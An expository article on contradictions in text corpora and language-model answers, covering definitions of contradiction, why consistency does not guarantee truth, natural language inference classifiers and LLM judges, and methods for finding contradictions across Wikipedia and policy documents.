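# Contradictions in training data and model beliefs, and whether consistency checks can correct biased sources

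## Contradiction, consistency and truth

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a corpus, a very large collection of texts, and those texts often contradict one another. Reference works disagree about dates, and old web pages give different figures from newer ones. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Researchers look for such contradictions, and some hope to use them to clean up a corpus or a model's answers. Whether that can work depends on how far consistency (freedom from contradiction) is evidence of truth, which is an older question from logic and philosophy.

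A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that nobody labels the statements in that text true or false. The model therefore gets no direct signal that separates errors from facts. Where the texts disagree, it can learn several versions, and the wording of a question may affect which one it gives.

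*Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same title, shows that the usual training objectives would produce some errors even from error-free text, so clashing texts are not the only cause. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models in several equivalent wordings, with randomness in the models' word choice turned off. In the worst combination of model and test, 47 percent of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. That count can include cases where a model answered one wording and declined another. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are no longer current.

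### What counts as a contradiction

In the strict sense, two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, a chapter of a free logic textbook, gives the example of "Jane's only brother is shorter than her" and "Jane's only brother is taller than her".

This standard is too narrow for most real text. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) proposed a looser one, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are consistent under the strict standard, because each could have sold the other a boat. But a reader who found both sentences in accounts of one sale would conclude that at least one account was wrong.

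Under either definition, the opposed claims must also concern the same thing, at the same time and in the same respect, a proviso that goes back to Aristotle (*Contradiction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results on how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage. One page put the number at 32 by 2022, and another put the current number at 37. Both can be right because they refer to different times, but without the dates the pages would seem to contradict each other.

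It is as hard to tell whether two statements are about the same thing as whether they are about the same time. In an example from de Marneffe and her coauthors, one text describes a moon 25 miles across and another describes a moon 5,100 kilometers across. These would contradict each other only if they described the same moon, but the first is about a moon of Pluto and the second is about Saturn's moon Titan. Often the wording alone doesn't show whether two texts have the same subject. Two reports of deadly attacks on Iraqi army convoys, with different places and tolls, probably describe two attacks, because such attacks were frequent. Two reports that President Kennedy was assassinated, one in Texas and the other in Washington, do contradict each other, because there was only one assassination. Readers need this background knowledge to recognize a contradiction, and so does any program for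 natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another.

A contradiction between two statements also does not show which one is false, and both may be. "The dog is black all over" and "the dog is white all over" cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown. The falsity of one statement guarantees the truth of the other only when one is the exact denial of the other, as with "the dog is black" and "the dog is not black".

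### Three statements that clash only together

Some sets of statements cannot all be true although every pair in them can. The Open Logic textbook has an example about a wild animal park:

- There are at least four giraffes at the park.
- There are no more than two Martians at the park.
- Every giraffe at the park is a Martian.

The statements "every giraffe in the park is a Martian", "there are at most two Martians in the park" and "there are at least four giraffes in the park" are jointly inconsistent. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot, because the first two limit the park to two giraffes. A checker that compares statements only two at a time will miss this. A set of statements is consistent when it contains neither a contradiction nor a joint inconsistency.

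The same thing happens outside textbooks. Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article says the oldest deciphered sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and dates it to the 28th or 27th century. A third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Neither the second nor the third article conflicts with the first by itself, but together they do. This counts as a contradiction only on the looser definition, because the date is approximate and misses the 28th century by about a decade.

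### Differences that are not contradictions

Many apparent contradictions are not real ones. Some reflect change over time, as with the marriage figures, where each number can be right for its own date.

Differences of definition are harder to classify. Cattan and colleagues found that search results for "When did Toyota first come?" gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the first release of a car. Under the strict definition, these statements do not contradict each other because they are not about the same thing. Semnani and colleagues nonetheless class 10.6 percent of the inconsistencies in their Wikipedia dataset as differences in the definition or interpretation of a term. There is a practical case for doing so, because a reader who does not know that two articles use a word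 in different senses will be misinformed.

Researchers also disagree about whether reports of conflicting claims count as contradictions. "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" can both be true, and Semnani and colleagues count it as an error when a detector flags such a pair. De Marneffe and colleagues do label conflicting reports as contradictions. One of their examples concerns Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot in 2005. Eyewitnesses said that he had jumped over the turnstile at a subway station, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked in casually. Both reports may accurately convey what their sources said, but he cannot have entered in both ways, and an investigator would want to know about the conflict. It is probably sensible to distinguish the reports, which are consistent, from their contents, which contradict each other.

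A text that omits a detail, or a whole subject, does not contradict one that includes it. For example, a page that dates the Titanic's departure to April 1912 is less detailed than one that gives 10 April 1912, but the two are consistent. A history of a war that describes one side's massacres and omits the other's may therefore mislead its readers without containing a false sentence or contradicting any other book.

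Cattan and colleagues give some idea of how these cases mix in practice. They had trained annotators examine the search results for 458 questions and sort any conflict by type. The annotators marked 297 of the questions as having some kind of conflict:

| Type of conflict | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answers differ but can all be correct | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Some sources out of date | 62 |
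| Some source simply wrong | 5 |

These proportions may not be typical of the web, because the researchers picked questions likely to provoke conflict and search engines rank unreliable pages lower. The collection contains so few outright errors that *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), a later study of the same questions, adds a version with planted misinformation. Still, a program that treated all 297 conflicts as errors to fix would do a lot of damage.

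### Detection, repair and correction

Discussions of "fixing inconsistencies" often conflate three responses to a real contradiction. Detection means establishing that the statements cannot all be true. Repair means changing or deleting statements until the contradiction is gone. Correction means replacing the false statement with a true one.

Another case from Semnani and colleagues shows the difference between detecting a contradiction and correcting it. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article on Costa gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. An editor could make the articles agree by changing Costa's age to 34, his birth year to 1907, or the year of the event from 1936 to 1931, but the arithmetic doesn't show which change is correct.

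The researchers' explanation relies on the birth date, which seems reasonable because a biography that gives an exact day is more likely to be right about its subject than a passing remark elsewhere. But that is a judgment about which source to trust, and the contradiction alone doesn't support it. Semnani and colleagues describe such contradictions as errors that require going back to the original sources.

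A bad repair is worse than leaving the error in place. If Costa was born in 1902, an editor who changes the year to 1907 turns one false statement into two and removes the contradiction, which was the only sign of an error.

### Why truth implies consistency but not the reverse

If every statement in a set is true, the set is consistent, because the actual world is a situation in which all the statements are true together. An inconsistent set must therefore contain at least one falsehood, so a consistency check can prove that an error exists without access to the right answer. Some philosophers hold that a few contradictions, such as those in certain logical paradoxes, are true, but that dispute does not affect claims about birth dates or population figures.

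The reverse does not hold, as four combinations of consistency and truth show:

| | Every statement is true | At least one statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | "Humans have 46 chromosomes." "Chimpanzees have 48." | "Humans have 48 chromosomes." "Chimpanzees have 48." |
| **Inconsistent** | Impossible | "Humans have 46 chromosomes." "Humans have 48 chromosomes." |

A set of claims can be consistent even if every one of them is false. For example, "humans have 48 chromosomes", "a normal human sperm cell carries 24" and "humans have as many chromosomes as chimpanzees" are all false but consistent with each other. Each claim also makes the others more likely. This relation is called mutual support, and it is stronger than consistency.

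Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024) describes how biologists believed for decades that humans have 48 chromosomes. Before 1923, guesses ranged from 8 to 64, so nearly all of them had to be wrong. Then Theophilus Painter, a biologist in Texas, examined thin slices of dividing cells, counted sometimes 46 and sometimes 48, and published 48. Textbooks around the world repeated the figure. Around the start of 1956, the geneticist Joe Hin Tjio used better methods of preparing cells and counted 46 chromosomes in more than 250 cells.

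The literature had gone from open disagreement to agreement on a wrong number. Painter's number was closer than most of the earlier guesses because of a better counting method, and the agreement that followed did not make it more accurate. Still, a consistency check that included the pictures in old textbooks could have flagged the error years earlier. When Tjio went back to those photographs, some of them clearly showed 46 chromosomes, contradicting the number the books agreed on in their text.

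That alarm would have come from observing cells. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), one can check whether an explanation is internally consistent without reference to external reality, but has to compare it with facts about the world to learn whether it is grounded.

### Random and systematic error

How much a consistency check achieves depends on whether the errors in the sources are random or systematic, two terms that come from measurement. Consulting another book corresponds to repeating a measurement. A random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines a systematic error as one that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error*, written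 for dietary research, adds that systematic error, or bias, departs from the true value in the same direction, and that taking more measurements does not reduce it.

Suppose a mountain is 2,400 meters high and five reference books give its height. In the first case, each book's figure comes from a separate survey with a small random error. In the second, all five figures come from one old survey made with a faulty instrument. In the third, four figures come from that old survey and the fifth comes from a new measurement.

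| | Heights in the five books (meters) | Pairs of books that clash | Average error (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate surveys | 2,390; 2,395; 2,400; 2,405; 2,410 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| One faulty survey | 2,460 in all five | 0 of 10 | 60 |
| Faulty survey, one new measurement | 2,460 in four; 2,400 in one | 4 of 10 | 48 |

Someone who judged the books only by their contradictions would rank the second set first, although it is the least accurate of the three. In the third set, the consistency check does detect a problem, but the obvious repair, adopting the majority figure, would overwrite the only correct one.

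In this example, consistency checks catch the random errors but miss the error that all the books share. With real sources, a random error goes unnoticed if only one book covers the subject. The checks can reveal a shared bias if another group of books leans the opposite way, or if the biased figure conflicts with other figures in the same books, such as the height of a neighboring peak and the difference in height between the two.

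## Deciding whether two statements contradict each other

A program that checks texts for consistency has to decide whether any two statements contradict each other. The standard tool is natural language inference (NLI), which compares a premise with a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" (the hypothesis is true if the premise is), "contradiction" or "neutral" (the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true).

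### Types of contradiction

De Marneffe and colleagues, who proposed the looser definition of contradiction, also sorted contradictions by what reveals them. Their main types are below. The examples for structure and world knowledge are shortened from theirs.

| Type | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The museum is open on Mondays. | The museum is closed on Mondays. |
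| Negation | The minister signed the treaty. | The minister never signed the treaty. |
| Number | The fire killed 12 people. | The fire killed 30 people. |
| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors as president of the European Commission. | Delors succeeded Santer as president of the European Commission. |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first foreign branches, dates from 1989. | Microsoft dates from 1989. |

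A program can often catch contradictions involving antonyms, negations or clashing numbers from the wording alone. In the structural example, both sentences contain the same words, so the program has to work out who succeeded whom. The Microsoft example is even harder, because the two sentences seem compatible to anyone who doesn't know that companies rarely open foreign branches in their first year.

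Early programs were bad at detecting contradictions. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) reports that on a standard test, only 23 percent of the pairs de Marneffe's program flagged were real contradictions, and the program found only 19 percent of the contradictions in the test. The paper also defines contradiction in terms of background knowledge. Statements T and H contradict each other, given a body of knowledge K, if K and T together imply that H is false, or K and H together imply that T is false.

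"Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" contradict each other, but "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" do not. To tell these cases apart, a program needs evidence that both sentences are about the same Mozart, that a person has only one birthplace, and that neither city is part of the other. Without geographic data, it would also flag "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Austria" as a contradiction. Such false alarms are common in web text. In one study, 110 of the 8,844 apparently contradictory pairs checked by hand were real contradictions.

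### How the training examples got their labels

Modern programs learn the task from large sets of labeled sentence pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Online workers read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis that was already labeled.

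The researchers used photos because it is otherwise unclear whether two sentences describe the same event. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other if they describe one sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Either rule for annotators gives odd results. If they never assume a shared event, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except between sweeping general claims. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event can't be both. A photo makes it natural to assume a shared event, because both captions have to fit the same scene.

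*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. Its corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs. It kept the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, since annotators had to write a sentence that was definitely incorrect "about the situation or event in the line".

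This assumption causes trouble when the trained program is applied to ordinary text. All five people who labeled the SNLI pair "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" called it a contradiction. They were right if the sentences are captions for a single photo, but nobody would see a conflict if the same sentences came from two web pages. Anyone who runs such a program on a corpus therefore has to establish separately that the two sentences are about the same thing.

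### From two texts to a verdict

A trained classifier labels a pair of texts in a few steps. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives the mathematics of the later steps.

1. The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker between them.
2. A pretrained language model processes the whole sequence and produces a list of numbers that represents it. Because both texts go in together, the model can compare the words of one with the words of the other.
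3. A final layer multiplies this list by a table of learned weights, which gives three scores, one for each label.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three.

Suppose the scores are 3 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −1 for entailment. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. During training, the program calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label people chose, and adjusts its weights to make the penalty smaller. When the program is used, somebody has to set a threshold for the probability of contradiction above which it flags a pair. With a threshold of 0.8 it flags this pair, and with 0.9 it doesn't. A high threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more contradictions.

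A general language model, used as a "judge", can do the same job without special training. The user writes a prompt that explains the three labels, includes the two texts and asks for one label. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, ran each prompt five times and took the most frequent answer.

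Either kind of program depends on details that the texts may leave out. For example, if one report gives the temperature of the water in a harbor as "59 degrees" and another gives it as "15 degrees", the two agree only if the first is in Fahrenheit and the second is in Celsius.

| First report | Second report | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 59 °F at noon on Tuesday | 15 °C at noon on Tuesday | Entailment, because the two temperatures are equal |
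| 59 °F at noon on Tuesday | 15 °F at noon on Tuesday | Contradiction |
| 59 °F at noon on Tuesday | 15 °C at noon on Wednesday | Neutral |

If the reports give only the bare numbers, the pair looks like a numerical contradiction. A well-informed judge might work out the units, since 59 °C is far too hot for harbor water, but it can't work out the day, which may appear only in the date at the top of the page. It is therefore sensible to give the judge the date and origin of each statement along with its text. Sagimbayeva's team avoided the problem by telling annotators and models to assume that the same person had made both statements on the same day.

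### Guessing the label without the premise

People asked to write false sentences tend to reuse the same patterns. One worker on the SNLI dataset, given a caption about a man inspecting a uniform, wrote "The man is sleeping", which would contradict almost any caption about a man doing something. A classifier trained on such sentences can learn that certain words usually go with the label "contradiction" and predict it without using the caption.

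To measure this, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained classifiers on hypotheses alone. One, built on the older language model BERT, labeled 72 percent of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. The same classifier reached 88 percent on pairs that GPT-4 had written, so GPT-4's sentences seem to contain similar but stronger giveaways.

A newer dataset about Southeast Asian cultures may have fewer giveaways in its hypotheses. When *SEA-NLI* (2026) gave two versions of the language model Gemma 3 only the hypothesis, they scored between 21 and 29 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. But this test is weaker if the models weren't trained on the dataset's hypotheses, which seems likely. Without a premise, a model may answer "neutral" most of the time and score low even on a dataset with many giveaways.

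The fault is probably worst in classifiers trained on a single dataset. A general model given instructions is less likely to rely on the quirks of SNLI, though its training text may have included SNLI.

### When people disagree about the label

Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs. At least three agreed on 98 percent of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58 percent. The figures for MultiNLI are almost the same.

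Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, used 1,599 MultiNLI pairs, each labeled by 100 people. "Contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs, but it was never unanimous, and on average only 62 percent of people chose it. These pairs are harder than most, because they were chosen from those on which only three of the original five annotators agreed. In one, the premise says that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the hypothesis says that "they" could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called this a contradiction. The others may have imagined organizers who had fixed the dates but could not yet announce them.

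The same study compared 13 language models as judges and found that the best ones handle clear cases well. On pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people had chosen the same label, the top model, Gemma 4 31B, chose that label 94 percent of the time. The three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 92 or 93 percent, and the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, scored 59 percent. But Gemma 4 31B labeled only 195 of the 275 disputed contradictions (71 percent) as contradictions. A stronger model might predict the majority's choice more often, but people would still disagree about those pairs.

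Chan and colleagues also asked the models to explain the contradictions away. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if Cassie buys it for her coworkers. An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the premise and adding it changed the judge's verdict from contradiction to entailment. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on about 62 percent of the 195 pairs. Some of these explanations may be far-fetched, since the scoring didn't measure plausibility. But the result suggests that a missing fact could reverse many verdicts of contradiction, and short extracts from documents leave out a lot of facts.

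### Contradictions in politics

Political statements are a harder test. Sagimbayeva and her coauthors collected 698 pairs, mostly from German and Swiss voting-advice websites, with some that language models had helped to write. At least five people labeled each pair, and the most frequent label became the official one:

| Label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Surface contradiction (the wording alone shows it) | 183 |
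| Factual inconsistency (knowledge of the world is needed) | 122 |
| Indirect inconsistency (the statements serve opposed values) | 179 |
| Consistent | 96 |
| Unrelated | 118 |

The researchers define inconsistency much more broadly than contradiction. They count "We will provide extensive social benefits" and "We will lower all taxes" as factually inconsistent, although a government could do both by borrowing. They count a party as indirectly inconsistent if it votes for data privacy and also promotes precisely targeted advertising. Someone looking for statements that cannot both be true would mainly want the surface contradictions.

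The team scored models and humans on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.62 at recognizing inconsistency of any type, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63. A single human, measured against the majority of the other annotators, scored 0.62. The researchers estimated that disagreement among the annotators limits the highest achievable score to about 0.79. Both models and humans did much worse at naming the type of inconsistency. For factual inconsistency, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.18, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.22, and individual humans scored 0.26.

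The labels are part of the difficulty. Labelers tied on about 16 percent of the pairs, and the team broke those ties at random. Because of a mistake in the survey, the same people labeled 190 of the pairs more than once, and when they changed their minds, they mostly switched from one type of inconsistency to another. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may score higher at recognizing inconsistency. It is less clear that they could do much better at separating the types, given how unsure people are about them.

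### Sensitivity to the instructions

The wording of the prompt can also cause a language model judge to make errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave ten openly available models five versions of the prompt for each of five tests. Moving the instruction within the prompt changed accuracy on classification tasks by tens of percentage points, and larger models were not reliably more consistent across prompts.

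The strongest models seem much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models correctly answered 97 to 99 percent of questions from the American law school admission test under every version of the instructions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that changing the prompt changed GPT-6 Luna's score on labeling emotions about as little as rerunning the same prompt did.

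None of these experiments tested judgments of contradiction, so they are only indirect evidence. If the same pattern holds for those judgments, the problem persists mainly in small models, which are also the ones that need little enough compute to run on millions of pairs.

One remedy is to use several prompts and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support for this. It applied 64 prompts per model to texts that people had already labeled, and answers often varied more on texts where human coders disagreed, though not for every model. Agreement among prompts is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of question classification, some prompts with low accuracy agreed with other prompts on up to 71 percent of answers.

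### Why checking pairs is not enough

A program that judged every pair of statements correctly would still miss a jointly inconsistent set such as the one about giraffes and Martians. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets can be arbitrarily large. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a region has three counties and four towns, and for every two towns some source says that they are in different counties. These six statements cannot all be true, because at least two of the four towns must share a county. But any five of them can be true together, so a program that compared statements five at a time would find no contradiction.

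Checking every small group also becomes impractical. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. He and colleagues instead ask a language model whether a whole set is consistent. If it isn't, their method splits the set in two and tests each half. If both halves pass, the conflict must involve statements from each, so the method includes one half in each check while it narrows down the other. It eventually finds a minimal conflicting group, which becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. If the model always judges correctly, the number of checks grows only with the size of that group times the logarithm of the size of the full set.

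Real judges are less reliable on large sets of statements, and one of the paper's constructions helps to explain why. An example is a ring of light switches with one statement for each neighboring pair, either "these two are in the same position" or "these two are in opposite positions." The statements are consistent only if the number of "opposite" statements is even. Switching any one statement from "same" to "opposite", or back, changes whether the set is consistent, so a judge that overlooks a single statement may get the answer wrong.

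Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, tested how well language models judge whether all the sentences in a set can be true together. They generated the sentences from templates and determined the correct answers with a theorem prover, a program that checks logic mechanically. To avoid easy cases, they chose combinations of set size and vocabulary for which roughly half of all sets were consistent. After training on 120,000 sets of one kind, two mid-sized models judged 88 or 89 percent of sets correctly when the sentences were simple, such as "Every artist is a beekeeper". With sentences such as "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him", they judged 70 or 71 percent correctly, where guessing would get 50. Accuracy fell further on sets with a larger vocabulary than those in training, so the models had probably learned patterns in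 the data rather than general rules of logic.

The team also tried three models without extra training, and only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current models.

### The judge's own knowledge

Ritter and colleagues' program took much of the background knowledge K in their formula from a dictionary database and a list of places, both of which anyone could inspect. A language model gets its background knowledge from its training text, which may include the same sources whose conflicting statements it is used to compare.

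Whether "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Austria" depends on which borders the judge applies. Salzburg is in Austria today, but when Mozart was born in 1756 it was a separate state under a prince-archbishop.

Mozart's birthplace matters little, but the same problem can arise in a live dispute. A judge trained mainly on Russian state media would probably label "The shipyard is in Sevastopol" and "The shipyard is in Russia" as consistent, while one trained mainly on Ukrainian sources would probably label them as contradictory. Each label would depend on one side's view of who owns Crimea, and a reader could not tell that from the label alone.

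Some experimental evidence suggests that stored knowledge interferes in this way. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) used surprisal to detect contradictions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word based on the words before it. They put each pair of statements into the form "Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]", averaged the surprisal of the main words in the hypothesis, and called the pair a contradiction if the average passed a threshold. They tested the method with four small models (3 to 4 billion parameters) on test sets where guessing would get 50 percent. It was right for 62 to 64 percent of SNLI pairs and 93 to 99 percent of pairs about capital cities.

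The high score on capitals partly reflects facts the models had already learned. "The capital of Malta is Brasília" is surprising with or without a premise, and one of the models, Qwen 3 4B, also did well when it was given only the hypothesis. The researchers then swapped the sentences, making the false statement about Malta the premise and the true one, with Valletta, the hypothesis. Qwen's accuracy fell, because the true statement was unsurprising even though it contradicted the premise. Accuracy still fell with the "since … therefore" wording, but by less.

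Surprisal is a cruder measure than a direct question. A Llama model in the study assigned low surprisal to "kitchen" in "John is in the kitchen" right after a sentence placing John in the bedroom, yet it recognized the contradiction when asked directly. Larger judge models that answer direct questions may also be better at ignoring their own knowledge. A user can help by stating the relevant background in the prompt, such as which country's claim to Sevastopol to assume. This makes the assumption visible but requires the user to choose a side.

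## Finding contradictions across a large corpus

A corpus of a million atomic facts (short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information) contains about 500 billion pairs. A judge that compared a thousand pairs a second would take almost 16 years. Even a small corpus has too many pairs for people to check. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 policy documents from a local government, whose 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs.

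Practical systems compare only the pairs that seem most likely to clash. They usually work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts. A sentence about Lúcio Costa's appointment to design a ministry, for example, yields one fact about his age and another about who appointed him.
2. A search program retrieves the passages closest in topic to each fact, perhaps 20 of them.
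3. A judge, either an NLI classifier or a general language model, decides whether any of those passages contradicts the fact.
4. A person checks whatever the judge flags.

With 20 passages per fact, a million facts produce at most 20 million comparisons, which is 25,000 times fewer than 500 billion. But any contradiction the search misses is lost, because there is no later step to find it.

Facts are also harder to match once a program has cut them out of their documents. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about vacation, overtime or purchases. The CLASH system therefore has a language model add a sentence of context to each clause before the search. The researchers tested this with contradictions they had planted. The added context raised the share of these that appeared in the search's top 20 results from 74 to 98 percent in a university's regulations, but only from 80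 to 81 percent in the local government's policies.

### Why a search by topic mixes agreement with contradiction

Most search programs of this kind use embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a passage, and passages on similar topics get similar lists. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

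Similarity scores measure whether two passages are about the same thing, and a contradiction is about the same thing as the statement it contradicts. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010". The sentence "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010" differs by only one number, so it is at least as similar to the original as a paraphrase such as "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200".

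Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *SparseCL* that cosine similarity cannot represent contradiction even in principle. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is also fairly close to C. Contradiction doesn't follow this pattern, since both sentences with the figure 1,200 contradict the one with 1,400 but agree with each other. Running a classifier on every pair would avoid the problem, but they found this was at least 200 times slower than comparing embeddings.

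Their alternative is to train a second embedding in which a contradiction differs from the original statement in only a few numbers, while a paraphrase differs slightly in many. They measure this with the Hoyer sparsity of the difference between two embeddings. For a difference of D numbers, it is

(√D − L1/L2) / (√D − 1),

where L1 is the sum of the numbers' absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four numbers, the difference (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sparsity of 1, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sparsity of 0. The program adds a weighted sparsity score to the cosine similarity, so the top results should be passages on the same topic that differ in one specific respect.

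SparseCL did very well on its first tests. In one, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and contradictions, and SparseCL's ranking score was 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for cosine similarity alone. But Banerjee and Usbeck found that 63 percent of this gain remained when they replaced every query's second embedding with an average one. As with the SNLI captions, GPT-4's contradictions can be recognized by their style.

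Banerjee and Usbeck then built a test from real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. The sentences from before and after each edit both went into the corpus, and a paraphrase of each served as a query. Style is no help here, because each sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another. They counted how often each method ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one:

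| Method | Contradiction ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.2% |
| SparseCL | 12.1% |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% |

MOLDCAST represents each passage as 16 short lists of numbers and scores a pair of passages higher the further apart their corresponding lists are. It seems to work mainly by detecting which numbers a sentence mentions. That suits Wikipedia, where many contradictions are numerical, but the method ignores the size of the numbers, so it treats "about 1,200" and "1,250" as no closer than 1,200 and 9,000.

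Ordinary search works better than these percentages suggest. The ranking scores for cosine similarity imply that the contradiction was among the top ten results for at least four-fifths of the queries, usually behind the sentence that agreed with the query. A topic search therefore finds most contradictions of this kind, and the judge has to separate them from the passages that agree.

Another option is to write a likely contradiction and search for text that resembles it. Given a rule that forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the CLASH system writes a rule that allows it and favors clauses similar to the invented rule. In the local government's policies, this raised the share of planted contradictions in the top 20 from 81 to 88 percent.

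### Why most flags can be wrong

Real contradictions are rare even among the pairs a search retrieves, so most of the pairs flagged by a seemingly accurate judge can be false alarms. Suppose a search retrieves a million pairs, of which 1,000 are real contradictions, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 10,890 pairs, of which only 900 would be real contradictions.

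| | Real contradictions | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8 percent, are correct. Catching every real contradiction would raise this only to 9 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 of the pairs that contain no contradiction.

A better search also helps. If it narrowed the candidates to 10,000 pairs without losing any real contradictions, 91 percent of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. But the remaining pairs would be the ones that look most like contradictions, so the judge would probably make more mistakes on them.

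The CLASH experiment shows how several stages can reduce false alarms. The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies. The search cut 1.5 million pairs to about 31,000, and a cheap model, GPT-5 mini, cut those to 490. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then judged each remaining pair, either from the two clauses alone or with five more clauses on each side.

| Stage | Planted contradictions kept | False alarms |
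|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 81 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 76 | 5 |

(The counts leave out pairs that matched a planted clause with the wrong partner.) The surrounding text helps because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exceptions in the next.

On these figures, 94 percent of the final flags were right, but that rate depends on the researchers having planted so many contradictions in a small corpus. When As Sami and colleagues ran the system on 27 volumes of US Defense Department personnel policy with nothing planted, it produced 30 candidates, and only two (about 7 percent) held up after a vote among four models and a manual check. That is probably a better guide to what a user would see than 94 percent. The researchers also found three real contradictions in the university's regulations, including one about a form for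 reporting discrimination, and none in the local government's policies.

### How much of Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues produced the 3.3 percent estimate for English Wikipedia with a system called CLAIRE. They define an atomic fact from a corpus as inconsistent if some set of documents in that corpus refutes it. Because the set can contain several documents, the definition also covers joint inconsistencies, such as the one about the Egyptian seal impression.

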